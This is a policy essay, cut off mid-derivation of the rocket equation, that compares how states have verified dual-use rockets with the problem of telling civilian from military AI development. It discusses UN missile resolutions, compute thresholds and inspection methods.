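# Lessons from verifying dual-use rockets for distinguishing civilian and military AI development

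## Why civilian and military rockets, and civilian and military AI, are hard to tell apart

Rockets and artificial intelligence (AI) are dual-use technologies, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. A rocket that puts a weather satellite into orbit has much the same engines, tanks and steering as one that carries a nuclear warhead to another continent. Since the 1950s, governments have tried, with mixed results, to work out which of the two a rival is building. AI raises a similar question because the same chips and trained models can serve hospitals, banks and armies. How much the experience with rockets can help with AI depends on how similar the civilian and military versions of each technology are, and on how many other uses each technology has.

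### How a launcher and a missile work

A space launch vehicle, or launcher, is a rocket that places a payload in orbit. Until the payload has separated and begun to coast, a launcher does the same things as a ballistic missile, which boosts a warhead that then falls to a target on Earth. Both burn propellant and expel the hot gas backwards through a nozzle, which pushes the rocket forward. Most of a rocket's weight at lift-off is propellant, so engineers build large rockets in stages, each with its own tanks and engine, that drop away once empty. Instruments on board sense the rocket's motion, and a control system tilts the thrust to keep it on course. After some minutes the last engine shuts down, and the payload separates and coasts.

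A satellite launch differs from a long-range missile flight mainly in speed, especially sideways speed, rather than height. A missile with a range of 10,000 km, on its most efficient path, climbs to about 1,300 km, well above many satellites. To stay in orbit, a payload must travel sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. At an altitude of 200 km, that takes about 7.8 km per second. The 10,000 km missile needs roughly 7.2 km per second, a little less than orbital speed, so it comes back down to the ground. A rocket with enough power for one of these jobs therefore has close to enough for the other.

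The bigger difference is that a warhead, unlike a satellite, has to return to Earth after the engines stop. It re-enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second, so it needs a shielded body called a re-entry vehicle, and it must land close to its target. Almudena Azcárate Ortega and Dmitry Stefanovich treat this as the most important distinction between the two kinds of rocket in chapter 4 of Podvig (2022), *Exploring Options for Missile Verification*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Some spacecraft also bring crews back to Earth, and early reconnaissance satellites returned capsules of film, but these returns do not require a warhead's accuracy.

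### What the two rockets share

The same chapter of Podvig's study reports that the US Congressional Research Service sorted rocket technologies into three groups, based on whether they are the same in missiles and space launchers, similar, or unique to missiles. The "same" group covers most of the rocket: the stage separation mechanisms, propellants, airframe, motor cases with their liners and insulation, engines, thrust steering systems, and exhaust nozzles. The "similar" group, which must be judged case by case, contains the re-entry vehicle, payload separation, and inertial guidance and control, which steers the rocket using instruments that sense its acceleration and rotation. Only the warhead is generally unique to missiles, so a state can develop nearly everything else openly under a space programme.

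Missiles and space launchers have long shared hardware. The Soviet R-7 was both the first intercontinental missile and the first space launcher, and the first American launcher came from the Redstone missile. The American Minotaur launchers still use stages from a retired missile. In China, the overlap extended to the production line. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report to Congress on satellite exports, described boosters that served both as Long March launchers and as deployed intercontinental missiles, which made it hard for outsiders to count the missiles.

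Most of this transfer was from missiles to launchers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found no country that had converted a launcher into a missile for many decades, although it reports that India and Israel used solid-fuel motors from their space programmes to advance their missiles. (The UNIDIR chapter describes both countries as borrowing from their missiles for their launchers, so the order of events is evidently open to dispute.) Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich call direct conversion "hard (and ineffective)". The designs differ because a launcher's operator wants the heaviest payload in a precise orbit, while a missile force wants accuracy on the ground and readiness to fire. Technology and, above all, people do move from space programmes to missile programmes. Any large space programme trains engineers who could later work on missiles, and Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich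 doubt that anyone will ever draw a firm line there.

### What civilian and military AI share

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The chips run a model, which is a procedure for turning an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. The model's behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which software sets through training. The software feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

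*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on AI and international security by an OpenAI employee, describes training in two stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge from very large datasets, for instance by making it predict the next word in text from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen dataset to make it more useful or more skilled in one field. In Hickey's example, a model that can recognise objects in general after pre-training might, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, identify the movements of an adversary's missiles. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The model's weights are stored in relatively small files, which anyone who has them can copy and run on suitable chips elsewhere.

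Civilian and military AI projects share nearly all of their ingredients. Hickey rated how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use of each one. The rating was very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for chips, medium for the software around a finished model, and high only for the physical equipment that the model works with. Military chips for use in the field tend to differ from civilian ones, since armed forces often want durability, security and reliability more than speed. That difference may help an outsider recognise military use of a processor inside a drone, but it helps much less with a model that sifts intelligence in a data centre, which could run on ordinary commercial chips.

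When sorted the same way as rockets, civilian and military AI are harder to tell apart. Chips, data centres, pre-training methods and general-purpose weights all belong under "same". Fine-tuning data might count as "similar", because labelled satellite images can support crop forecasts as well as targeting. There may be nothing that has to go under "unique", because a model can analyse intercepted messages or plan military supplies without a weapon, whereas a rocket needs a warhead to do a missile's job.

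Conversion time, the time needed to turn a permitted civilian capability into a usable military one, is also shorter for AI than for rockets. A launcher needs considerable modification before it can serve as a long-range missile. A civilian model may need only a copy of its weights and some fine-tuning, which Hickey describes as far cheaper than pre-training. Fitting a model into an existing weapon system takes more work, including military testing and special hardware, so the difference between AI and rockets is greatest for software-only uses.

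### Monitoring and verification

In arms control, monitoring means collecting information about another party's activities, with or without an agreement. Verification means using that information and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the verification process into five parts. The first is treaty language, which sets out what the parties may and may not do. The second is monitoring systems, which gather data either from outside the other country, through a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts ("national technical means"), or from inside it, through inspectors and sensors that the treaty allows. Third, analysts sort the data and compare sources.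 Fourth, political leaders evaluate whether the evidence amounts to compliance, which is "almost always a matter of judgment" because some uncertainty always remains after the analysis. The fifth part, resolution, follows if they decide that it does not, and can involve talks, a military response or, in the extreme, withdrawal.

Satellite photographs of a new launch site and records of a data centre's electricity use are both forms of monitoring. They can verify compliance only if there is an obligation to compare them with. Podvig points out that this obligation need not come from a treaty, since states can also take on obligations unilaterally or the international community can impose them. Better sensors improve monitoring, but they cannot make a vague obligation precise.

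### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that every modern arms control deal has limited something with some civilian value. Being dual use therefore cannot by itself explain why some agreements succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe propose two measures to use instead.

Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, are developed separately, and are deployed differently, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a cheater can pass off military work as civilian, so the other side has to monitor more closely, through better intelligence or more intrusive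 inspections.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe gauge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the inspected country. If a treaty limited armed drones, for example, inspectors visiting a civilian drone factory might learn about weak points in other military drones, how many drones the country could build in a war, where to bomb the factory, and commercial designs worth stealing. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals much less. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use visits to nuclear sites for industrial espionage, but they raised no military risk beyond the nuclear programme.

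States can still verify limits on a technology when its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, or when it has many civilian uses, as long as only one of these is true. Nuclear technology is hard to tell apart but has few uses, so states accepted intrusive inspections. Warships have many civilian relatives but are easy to recognise by their guns and armour, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without cooperative inspection. When a technology has both problems, states need more access to verify limits, but that access also exposes the most information. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

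| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets from 1970; satellites and spacecraft, 1957–1970 | Long-range rockets, 1944–1970; nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Aircraft; warships; conventional explosives | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; satellites and spacecraft from 1970 |

### The evidence from 24 technologies

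To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves since the industrial revolution. No standard list exists, so they started with earlier lists by historians, economists and the US government and, as their appendix explains, kept only weapons and platforms that carry weapons. They then checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Their rule excluded components, technologies that merely improve a weapon, support and transport, and means of production, which left 24 technologies. Five of these changed character over time and count twice, which makes 29 episodes, each with a case study and a high or low score on both measures.

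In the paper's own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. That is a good result, but the same two people wrote the scoring rules, scored the cases and graded the outcomes, and some placements look generous. For example, chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 both score as hard to tell apart, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet chemical technology, which has a treaty with intrusive inspections, is placed among the solvable cases, while biotechnology, whose treaty has no verification measures, is placed in the dead zone.

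Civilian and military long-range rockets were hard to tell apart in the early years, though this later changed. A US intelligence estimate of December 1962 identified the main Soviet space facilities but found that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked for inspections of launcher plants as well as missile plants. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Long-range rockets had few uses throughout, partly because they were expensive: an American Titan II missile cost $20.7 million in 2022 dollars, and its hardened launch site another $78 million. Shorter-range missiles were cheaper and had more uses.

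By 1971 American analysts could easily tell space launchers from missiles, because launchers had grown larger and still flew from open pads, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. In the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit intercontinental missiles.

Other historians credit better reconnaissance satellites, or the rough nuclear parity that the Soviet Union had reached by then. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate focused on differences between the rockets, with little about improved cameras. This partly supports their view, but a country can recognize a missile by its silo only if it can photograph the silo, so the effect of those differences is hard to separate from the effect of better satellites. Their appendix also reports that in 1964 US officials privately feared that inspections might expose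 details of American warheads, and decided that inspecting such plants was not in the national interest. Secrecy could therefore obstruct inspections even for a technology with few uses. Vaynman and Volpe warn that closer production ties between launchers and missiles in Iran, China and North Korea could make the two hard to distinguish again.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They think military systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any clue to their purpose deep inside the code, and that states will refuse to let inspectors see that code because the same technology runs through so many of their other systems. Hickey agrees that AI is highly integrated and that its military and civilian uses are generally hard to tell apart, but thinks the difficulty of telling them apart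 varies a good deal between stages of development.

The prediction is an extrapolation, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. The exclusion rule left out semiconductors and high-performance computers, the technologies closest to AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe gave both a quick score, rating them as highly integrated and their civilian and military versions as hard to tell apart, but did not count them as evidence. Governments had never seriously tried to limit these technologies by treaty and had little to gain from doing so, so little could be inferred about the technologies from the absence of agreements. Governments may now have more to gain from limiting AI.

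Long-range rockets have two main uses, delivering warheads and launching payloads into space, whereas AI has many, in offices, laboratories and armed forces. This difference is a known weakness of the comparison. An inspector at a missile base learns mostly about missiles, but one with unrestricted access to a data centre might see trade secrets, customers' data and military work that no agreement covers. Rocket verification methods that relied on access will therefore expose more unrelated sensitive information when states apply them to AI. Inspectors observing from a distance will also have fewer outward differences between civilian and military work to look for.

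In this respect AI resembles satellites and spacecraft after 1970 more than rockets. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets check that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information revealed by closer inspection could pose an "unacceptable risk". Three years later the two governments signed a missile treaty with highly intrusive inspections, so hostility between them cannot fully explain why they failed to limit anti-satellite weapons.

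Still, "insurmountable" is probably too strong. Vaynman and Volpe define AI by its algorithms, and their argument applies most strongly to a treaty banning military AI as a category, because inspectors would have to infer a system's purpose from its code. A limit on the number of chips or on training compute would not require this, although it would also restrict civilian work. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating use rather than possession. They acknowledge that violations would then come to light only after the damage is done.

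## Deciding what an agreement forbids

Governments have used four kinds of rules to separate permitted rockets from forbidden ones: banning a technology outright, capping a measured capability, forbidding designs meant for a particular purpose, and judging launches by their declared use. A rocket can be legal under one kind of rule and illegal under another, so the wording determines what an inspector has to prove.

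| Basis of the rule | Rocket example | AI counterpart | What an inspector has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology used | No launches with ballistic missile technology (North Korea) | No training run above a set amount of compute | That the launch or training run took place |
| Measured capability | Cap on the power of solid-fuel launchers (South Korea) | No model that passes a test of dangerous capability | That a measurement exceeds the limit |
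| Design intent | No missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons (Iran) | No model built for military purposes | What the designers were aiming at |
| Declared use | Launches allowed if they really carry a satellite | Access only for declared users and purposes | That the actual use differs from the declared one |

### Banning the technology

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the UN Security Council demanded in resolution 1718 that the country carry out no further "launch of a ballistic missile". That wording left it unclear whether satellite launches were banned. On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a large rocket that it said carried a communications satellite, though nothing seems to have reached orbit. *Update Report No. 1*, a briefing written that week by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, set out the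 disagreement. China and Russia held that all states may use space peacefully, so the launch was legal unless it turned out that there had been no satellite on board. The United States, Japan and the Europeans held that resolution 1718 covered any use of ballistic missile technology, whatever the intention.

UN News' *Security Council condemns DPR Korea's recent launch* reports that the Council soon agreed on a statement that the launch had contravened resolution 1718. After North Korea's second nuclear test in May 2009, the Council changed the wording of the ban in resolution 1874 to cover "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Space launchers share that technology, so the ban covers every rocket able to reach orbit. In April 2012 the Council made this explicit by condemning any such launch "even if characterized as a satellite launch or space launch vehicle".

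This is the easiest of the four rules to check, because other countries' radars and satellites can detect a large launch from outside, whatever its payload. The UN's sanctions committee for North Korea and its panel of experts had no access to the country's facilities, according to the chapter on launchers in Podvig's study, but they hardly needed it to check this rule.

The rule also forbids every peaceful launch. Few states would accept that voluntarily, and the Security Council had to impose it on North Korea. North Korea still launched satellites in December 2012 and February 2016, although the clear wording made it harder to argue that these launches were legal.

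### The Leap Day deal and declared use

In February 2012, when Resolution 1874 was already in force, the United States and North Korea made a separate, more loosely worded deal. Their negotiators met in Beijing on 23 and 24 February, and each government published its own statement on 29 February. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would send 240,000 tons of food aid. Sixteen days after the statements, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite for the centenary of its founder's birth. It launched the rocket on 13 April. Kim (2012), in *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Kills U.S. Deal*, reported that the rocket broke into about 20 pieces over the Yellow Sea and that the launch effectively ended the deal.

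The United States and North Korea disagreed about whether their agreement covered satellite launches. In the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*, the American negotiator recalled making clear that any launch, including a satellite launch, would be a "deal breaker". North Korea insisted that it had explained in all three rounds of talks that satellite launches were not included. Both accounts could be true, since each side may have stated its position and believed that this was enough.

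According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"*, the two governments had no shared text to settle whether the deal covered space launches. Their separate statements referred only to "long-range missile launches". In Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis put much of the blame on the American side. North Korea's statement had left out the words "of any kind", which the two countries had used in 1999 and which probably covered space launches. Lewis thought the omission should have been a warning, and pointed out that telling North Korea something "is not the same thing" as North Korea agreeing to it. The American negotiators could have borrowed the phrase from resolution 1874, although North Korea might then have refused the deal.

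North Korea was in effect asking others to judge the rocket by its declared use. China and Russia had proposed a stricter version of this test in 2009, under which a launch was peaceful if the satellite was real. An inspector would have to examine the payload before launch or find it in orbit afterwards. If the rocket failed, as it did in 2009 and April 2012, only an examination before launch could show whether the satellite was real. Even a real satellite would not prove that the launch was peaceful, because the flight still gives engineers practice with stages and engines that a missile could use.

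A rule based on declared use works better when inspectors can keep checking that use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states may use nuclear material for energy, and safeguards are meant to detect any diversion to weapons. The chapter in Podvig's study notes that rockets have no similar system. It suggests that many states with new space programmes would willingly promise to keep them peaceful, and that such a promise would need some means of verification. That might reassure neighbours about a state whose programme is peaceful, but North Korea would probably not have accepted it.

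### Judging the purpose of a design

Iran's launchers raised a different problem, because the rule depended on what a missile was designed for. In resolution 1929 (2010), the Security Council prohibited "any activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using ballistic missile technology. In 2015 it replaced that resolution with resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal between Iran and world powers to limit Iran's nuclear programme and softened the missile clause in three places. The Council now "called upon" Iran to refrain from the activity instead of prohibiting it. The clause applied to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons, instead of all those capable of it. It also now referred to launches using "such" technology, which tied the wording on launches to missiles designed for that purpose.

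On 15 January 2019 Iran failed to put a satellite into orbit with its Simorgh launcher. In *Letter dated 22 February 2019*, Britain's UN ambassador passed on a complaint from France, Germany and the United Kingdom that the Simorgh used engines and other technology from two Iranian missiles (Pierce, 2019). The three governments called both missiles "inherently capable" of delivering nuclear weapons because they could carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, a standard borrowed from an export-control regime. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, disagreed in *Iran's Satellite Launch*. He argued that resolution 2231 covered missiles according to their intended purpose, not their inherent capability, and that Iran had plainly built the Simorgh to launch satellites.

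The argument resumed after 22 April 2020, when Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched what Iran called its first "military satellite" on a new rocket, the Qased. France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 3 June 2020* defined "designed to be capable" as "having the capabilities by virtue of technical design, regardless of claimed intent". The Qased's first stage was a Shahab-3 missile, which could carry a nuclear weapon, so the three governments thought the Qased could too.

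Iran had already answered a similar complaint from the United States in its *Letter dated 26 May 2020*. Its best argument was that negotiators had added "designed to be" after long talks, precisely to exclude Iranian missiles built for conventional warheads. Iran also pointed out that the resolution did not mention space launchers, and claimed that its launchers did not use identical technology and could not deliver a nuclear weapon. Iran's *Letter dated 8 June 2020* repeated this case in reply to the Europeans and dismissed their references to the mobile launch pad and the military operator as "arbitrary conclusions".

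Russia sided with Iran. Its *Letter dated 9 June 2020* noted that the 500 kg and 300 km standard appeared nowhere in the resolution. It also quoted a UN expert panel, which had found in 2012 that an earlier Iranian launcher "was not designed to carry a nuclear weapon" although it was derived from two missiles that could carry one. The Europeans had said that states also used the standard to carry out another resolution, which bars private groups from having the means to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia argued that if the standard applied regardless of intent, that resolution would forbid any private company to build a space launcher.

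Neither reading fits the text well. The European definition makes "designed to be capable" mean almost the same as "capable", so "designed to be" adds little. But the clause on launches using "such" technology supports the European reading more than its critics acknowledge. Elleman accepted that the Shahab-3 showed clear signs of nuclear intent, and the Simorgh used Shahab-3 engines, so a Simorgh launch could well count as using "such" technology. Elleman and Russia both stopped quoting the sentence just before that clause. Iran quoted the clause and replied that the technologies were not identical.

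To enforce this rule, an inspector would have to establish what the engineers intended, from documents or features of the rocket that make sense only for a nuclear weapon. Podvig's study reports that the 2020 dispute remained unresolved because nobody had agreed which missiles counted as "designed to be capable", a question that more evidence about the Qased would not have settled.

### What changed in September 2025

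The missile clause in resolution 2231 expired as scheduled in October 2023, eight years after the deal's adoption day. For almost two years afterwards, no UN rule limited Iran's own missile work. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal and started the procedure for restoring the earlier sanctions, which would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A draft resolution to keep them lifted failed in September by 4 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The sanctions took effect again on 28 September. They included a ban on activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", according to Nichols (2025) in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

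The return of UN sanctions on Iran restored, on paper, the stricter wording of 2010. The rule is a prohibition again, it no longer depends on Iran's intentions, and its clause on launches covers ballistic missile technology in general. FDD's *Latest Launch by Tehran Reflects Regime Interest in Longer-Range Missiles* (2025), from a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, described an apparent launcher test from a known space launch pad about a week before the sanctions returned. No UN missile clause covered that test, but the restored text would cover the same test if it took place two weeks later.

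Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions returned. They hold that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with the UN measures against Iran. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel that was to monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, described the vote as the end of independent monitoring. The rule's wording is clearer than it was in 2020, but the Council's permanent members now disagree about whether the rule is in force.

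### Capping a measured capability

The United States and South Korea avoided most of these arguments by setting a numerical limit. Under guidelines the two allies agreed on, South Korea could develop liquid-fuel launchers freely, but a solid-fuel launcher could have a total impulse of no more than 1 million pound-seconds, or about 4.4 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time. Solid-fuel rockets suit a missile force because they can stand ready for years and fire at short notice. The cap was meant to keep South Korea from developing a long-range missile under the guise of a space launcher.

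An inspector could check this limit without asking about anyone's intentions. The mass and type of propellant determine the maximum total impulse a motor can deliver, and a ground test measures the actual impulse directly. Less than two tonnes of ordinary solid propellant can produce 1 million pound-seconds.

The cap was also far too low for a rocket to put a useful satellite into orbit. When the two governments lifted it in July 2020, Kim Hyun-chong, a deputy national security adviser to South Korea's president, said that such a launch needed 50 or 60 million pound-seconds. The cap had therefore effectively banned solid-fuel space launchers, much like the rule for North Korea. South Korea wanted cheaper launches for its space industry and its own reconnaissance satellites to watch North Korea, so even the "civilian" use that the cap had blocked was partly military. The two governments scrapped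 the remaining missile guidelines in May 2021, and in December 2023 a South Korean solid-fuel rocket put a satellite into orbit.

Other capabilities are harder to quantify. UN inspectors in Iraq had to enforce a 150 km limit on missile range, but how far a missile can fly depends on its payload and flight path. In Podvig's study, Markus Schiller finds it extremely difficult to write a definitive formula for range. He thinks parties could instead agree on a set of performance figures and check them with reasonable access to the missile and its flight tests. Podvig adds that the United States and Russia could have resolved their dispute over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles if the treaty had included a way to verify the range of a cruise missile.

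### Training compute as a limit

Of these rules, the South Korean cap is the most like a limit on training compute. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by time, and training compute is operations per second multiplied by time. Both measure inputs, which are easier to count than the capabilities they produce.

Several governments already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this with an American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 also sets its threshold at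 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The United Kingdom has no threshold and relies on developers agreeing to have their models tested.

None of these laws forbids a training run or helps separate civilian from military models, and the EU's Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. An arms control agreement could use the same unit of measurement, but it would need a different rule.

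Training an ordinary model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Two compute the model's output, and four calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is twelve times the EU's threshold and slightly above California's. If 50,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second, and the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

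A limit on speed alone would have missed this run. The American order also required companies to report clusters that had very fast connections between chips and could exceed 10^20 operations a second. The example cluster sustains a fifth of that speed, and even its theoretical peak, perhaps two or three times higher, would be too slow to require reporting. It passes the training threshold by running for long enough.

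An agreement would also have to specify which weights to count, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If the example model had 1 trillion weights but used only 50 billion for each token, the same training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, less than the EU's threshold. The agreement would then have to settle whether failed runs, later rounds of training and the production of artificial training data count towards the total.

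Proving a violation means finding one run above the limit. Showing that a country has had no such run is much harder, because the inspector has to account for nearly all of its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, break the task into steps. Inspectors locate the chips, set aside facilities that could not support a large run, and check what the remaining facilities have been doing. The country then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

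The example run uses about 83 million chip-hours. A country with 1 million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so inspectors could account for 99% of them and still miss the whole run. Nobody currently checks even the declared totals independently. Ansari notes that the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that companies report themselves.

### How a fixed threshold ages

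A rocket needs roughly the same impulse to reach orbit today as it did in 1957. Lighter materials and better engines help, but nobody will get a useful satellite into orbit with one-fiftieth as much. AI has no known equivalent limit, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that this requirement was halving about every eight months for language models. The estimate is uncertain, and later improvements may have been faster. If the rate holds, a developer could match the example model using fewer than 10^26 operations after about two months, and fewer than 10^25 after about two years and three months. The threshold would then no longer cover the newer model, even though it would be just as capable.

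Heavier use of inference has a similar effect. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model can use a hundred times more compute on a question by writing 100,000 tokens of working instead of 1,000. It can also make many attempts and keep the best. None of this counts as training, but on some tasks, especially those where answers are easy to check, it can let a model with less training catch up. If a hundredfold increase in inference made up for a tenfold cut in training, the example would need only 1.2 × 10^25 operations of training, and one more year of better algorithms would take it well under the EU's threshold. The amount of training that extra inference can replace varies greatly between tasks, and for some tasks extra inference hardly helps.

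Ansari lists other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), fine-tune an existing model, or spread training across several sites that report separately. Scher and Thiergart treat pre-training compute as a proxy for risk, and accept that agreements may later have to cover inference and the training that follows pre-training.

According to Ansari, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run just reaches 10^25 operations will reach 10^26 in about 20 months, so a threshold that only a few companies cross at first soon applies to many. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU AI Act's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act allows changes but has no formula for them.

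Raising the compute limit keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but leaves more capable models unregulated. Lowering it as algorithms improve would cover those models, but also many more developers. After five years of threefold annual improvement, matching the example model's capability would take only about 5 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 of the same chips could perform in two weeks. A limit that low would cover ordinary companies and universities. South Korea and the United States changed their missile guidelines several times, but they were allies. Rivals would have to renegotiate a compute limit every year or two, or agree at the start on a formula for changing it.

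### Tests, purposes and users

A test of dangerous capabilities avoids this ageing problem because inspectors examine the finished model. An agreement might forbid any model that can, for instance, plan a successful attack on a power grid. Inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the model actually in use, and test it without exposing its weights or their own test questions. Scher and Thiergart expect simple technical tools for this fairly soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-funded government. They also think the science of evaluation is too immature to verify many of the properties that matter.

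Passing a test proves that a model has the capability, but failing it proves much less. The tester may have prompted the model badly, and the owner may later fine-tune it on military data or give it better tools. Hickey makes a related point that rivals cannot be sure what each other's models could do in other settings or after further training. An inspector who measures a rocket motor faces less of this uncertainty, because the owner cannot make the motor fifty times more powerful overnight.

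A ban on military purpose would quickly lead to the same dispute as in the Iranian case. Suppose a treaty prohibited models "designed to be capable" of military intelligence analysis. The European reading of that phrase, which is based on technical design regardless of claimed intent, would make nearly every strong general-purpose model illegal. Iran's reading would prohibit hardly any, because developers build such models for everyone. Hickey gives the examples of a customer-support model that could analyse intelligence and a medical model that could sort battlefield casualties. The paper's remedies include limits on specific weapon platforms. These would be easier to define, since a weapon has a military purpose whatever its software was first built for, but they would not cover planning, intelligence or most other uses in a data centre.

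The last option is to rely on declared users. A cloud company can check who its customers are, who owns them and what they say they want the chips for. Ansari thinks such checks are technically straightforward for a single provider and could work fairly soon. A provider could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer could still evade this tracking by dividing the work among several providers or countries.

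An inspector would then have to prove that a customer was not who it claimed to be, or had used the chips for something else. Identity checks can help show who the customer is, but they reveal little about how it uses the chips and nothing about what happens to a model after training. A hospital group could truthfully declare its identity and purpose, train a medical model, and later give an army a copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that others can check how people use the model for as long as it runs.

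## Reading purpose from how a programme is built, tested and used

When a rule depends on a programme's purpose, other governments have to infer it from what the programme builds, tests and practises. They can learn little from a single rocket, because a space launcher and a missile share most of their parts. But a missile force also needs many rockets that can fire at short notice, warheads that survive re-entry, and crews who know how to use them, while a space programme needs almost none of this.

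### Signs of a missile programme

The physicist Peter Zimmerman drew up a list of signs in chapter 11 of Hayes (1996), *Space Power Interests*. He borrowed the term "functionally-related observable differences" from the 1979 SALT II arms treaty. The term means outward features, tied to function, that distinguish a permitted system from a forbidden one.

One such difference is the balance between production and launches. Zimmerman expected a new space programme to build rockets about as fast as it launches them, since storing them costs money and one design can carry many kinds of satellite. A missile force needs a larger stock. Zimmerman considered one or two unused boosters normal for a space programme, ten a "cause for concern", and 25 grounds for active suspicion. Zimmerman based these figures on experience and on a comparison of American production of space boosters and missiles, and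 offered them only as illustrations.

Outsiders can count launches. They can also estimate a factory's production capacity by measuring its floor area in satellite images and working out how many rockets of a given size could pass through it. Actual output may be lower, and a government may also build too large a factory because it has unrealistic hopes for its space industry.

Zimmerman thought that half a dozen scientific launches a year by a country such as India would almost be enough to mark its programme as military, a threshold that now looks dated. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, counted 193 American, 93 Chinese and 17 Russian launches in 2025, together more than double the three countries' total for 2020. Companies that launch broadband satellites in batches have commercial reasons to keep a fast production line and some spare rockets. But it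 would still be hard to explain for commercial reasons why a stock of rockets kept growing while launches did not.

Propellants are another sign, for a reason that follows from the rocket equation. If gravity and air resistance are ignored, the speed a rocket gains is:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at ignition / mass at burnout)

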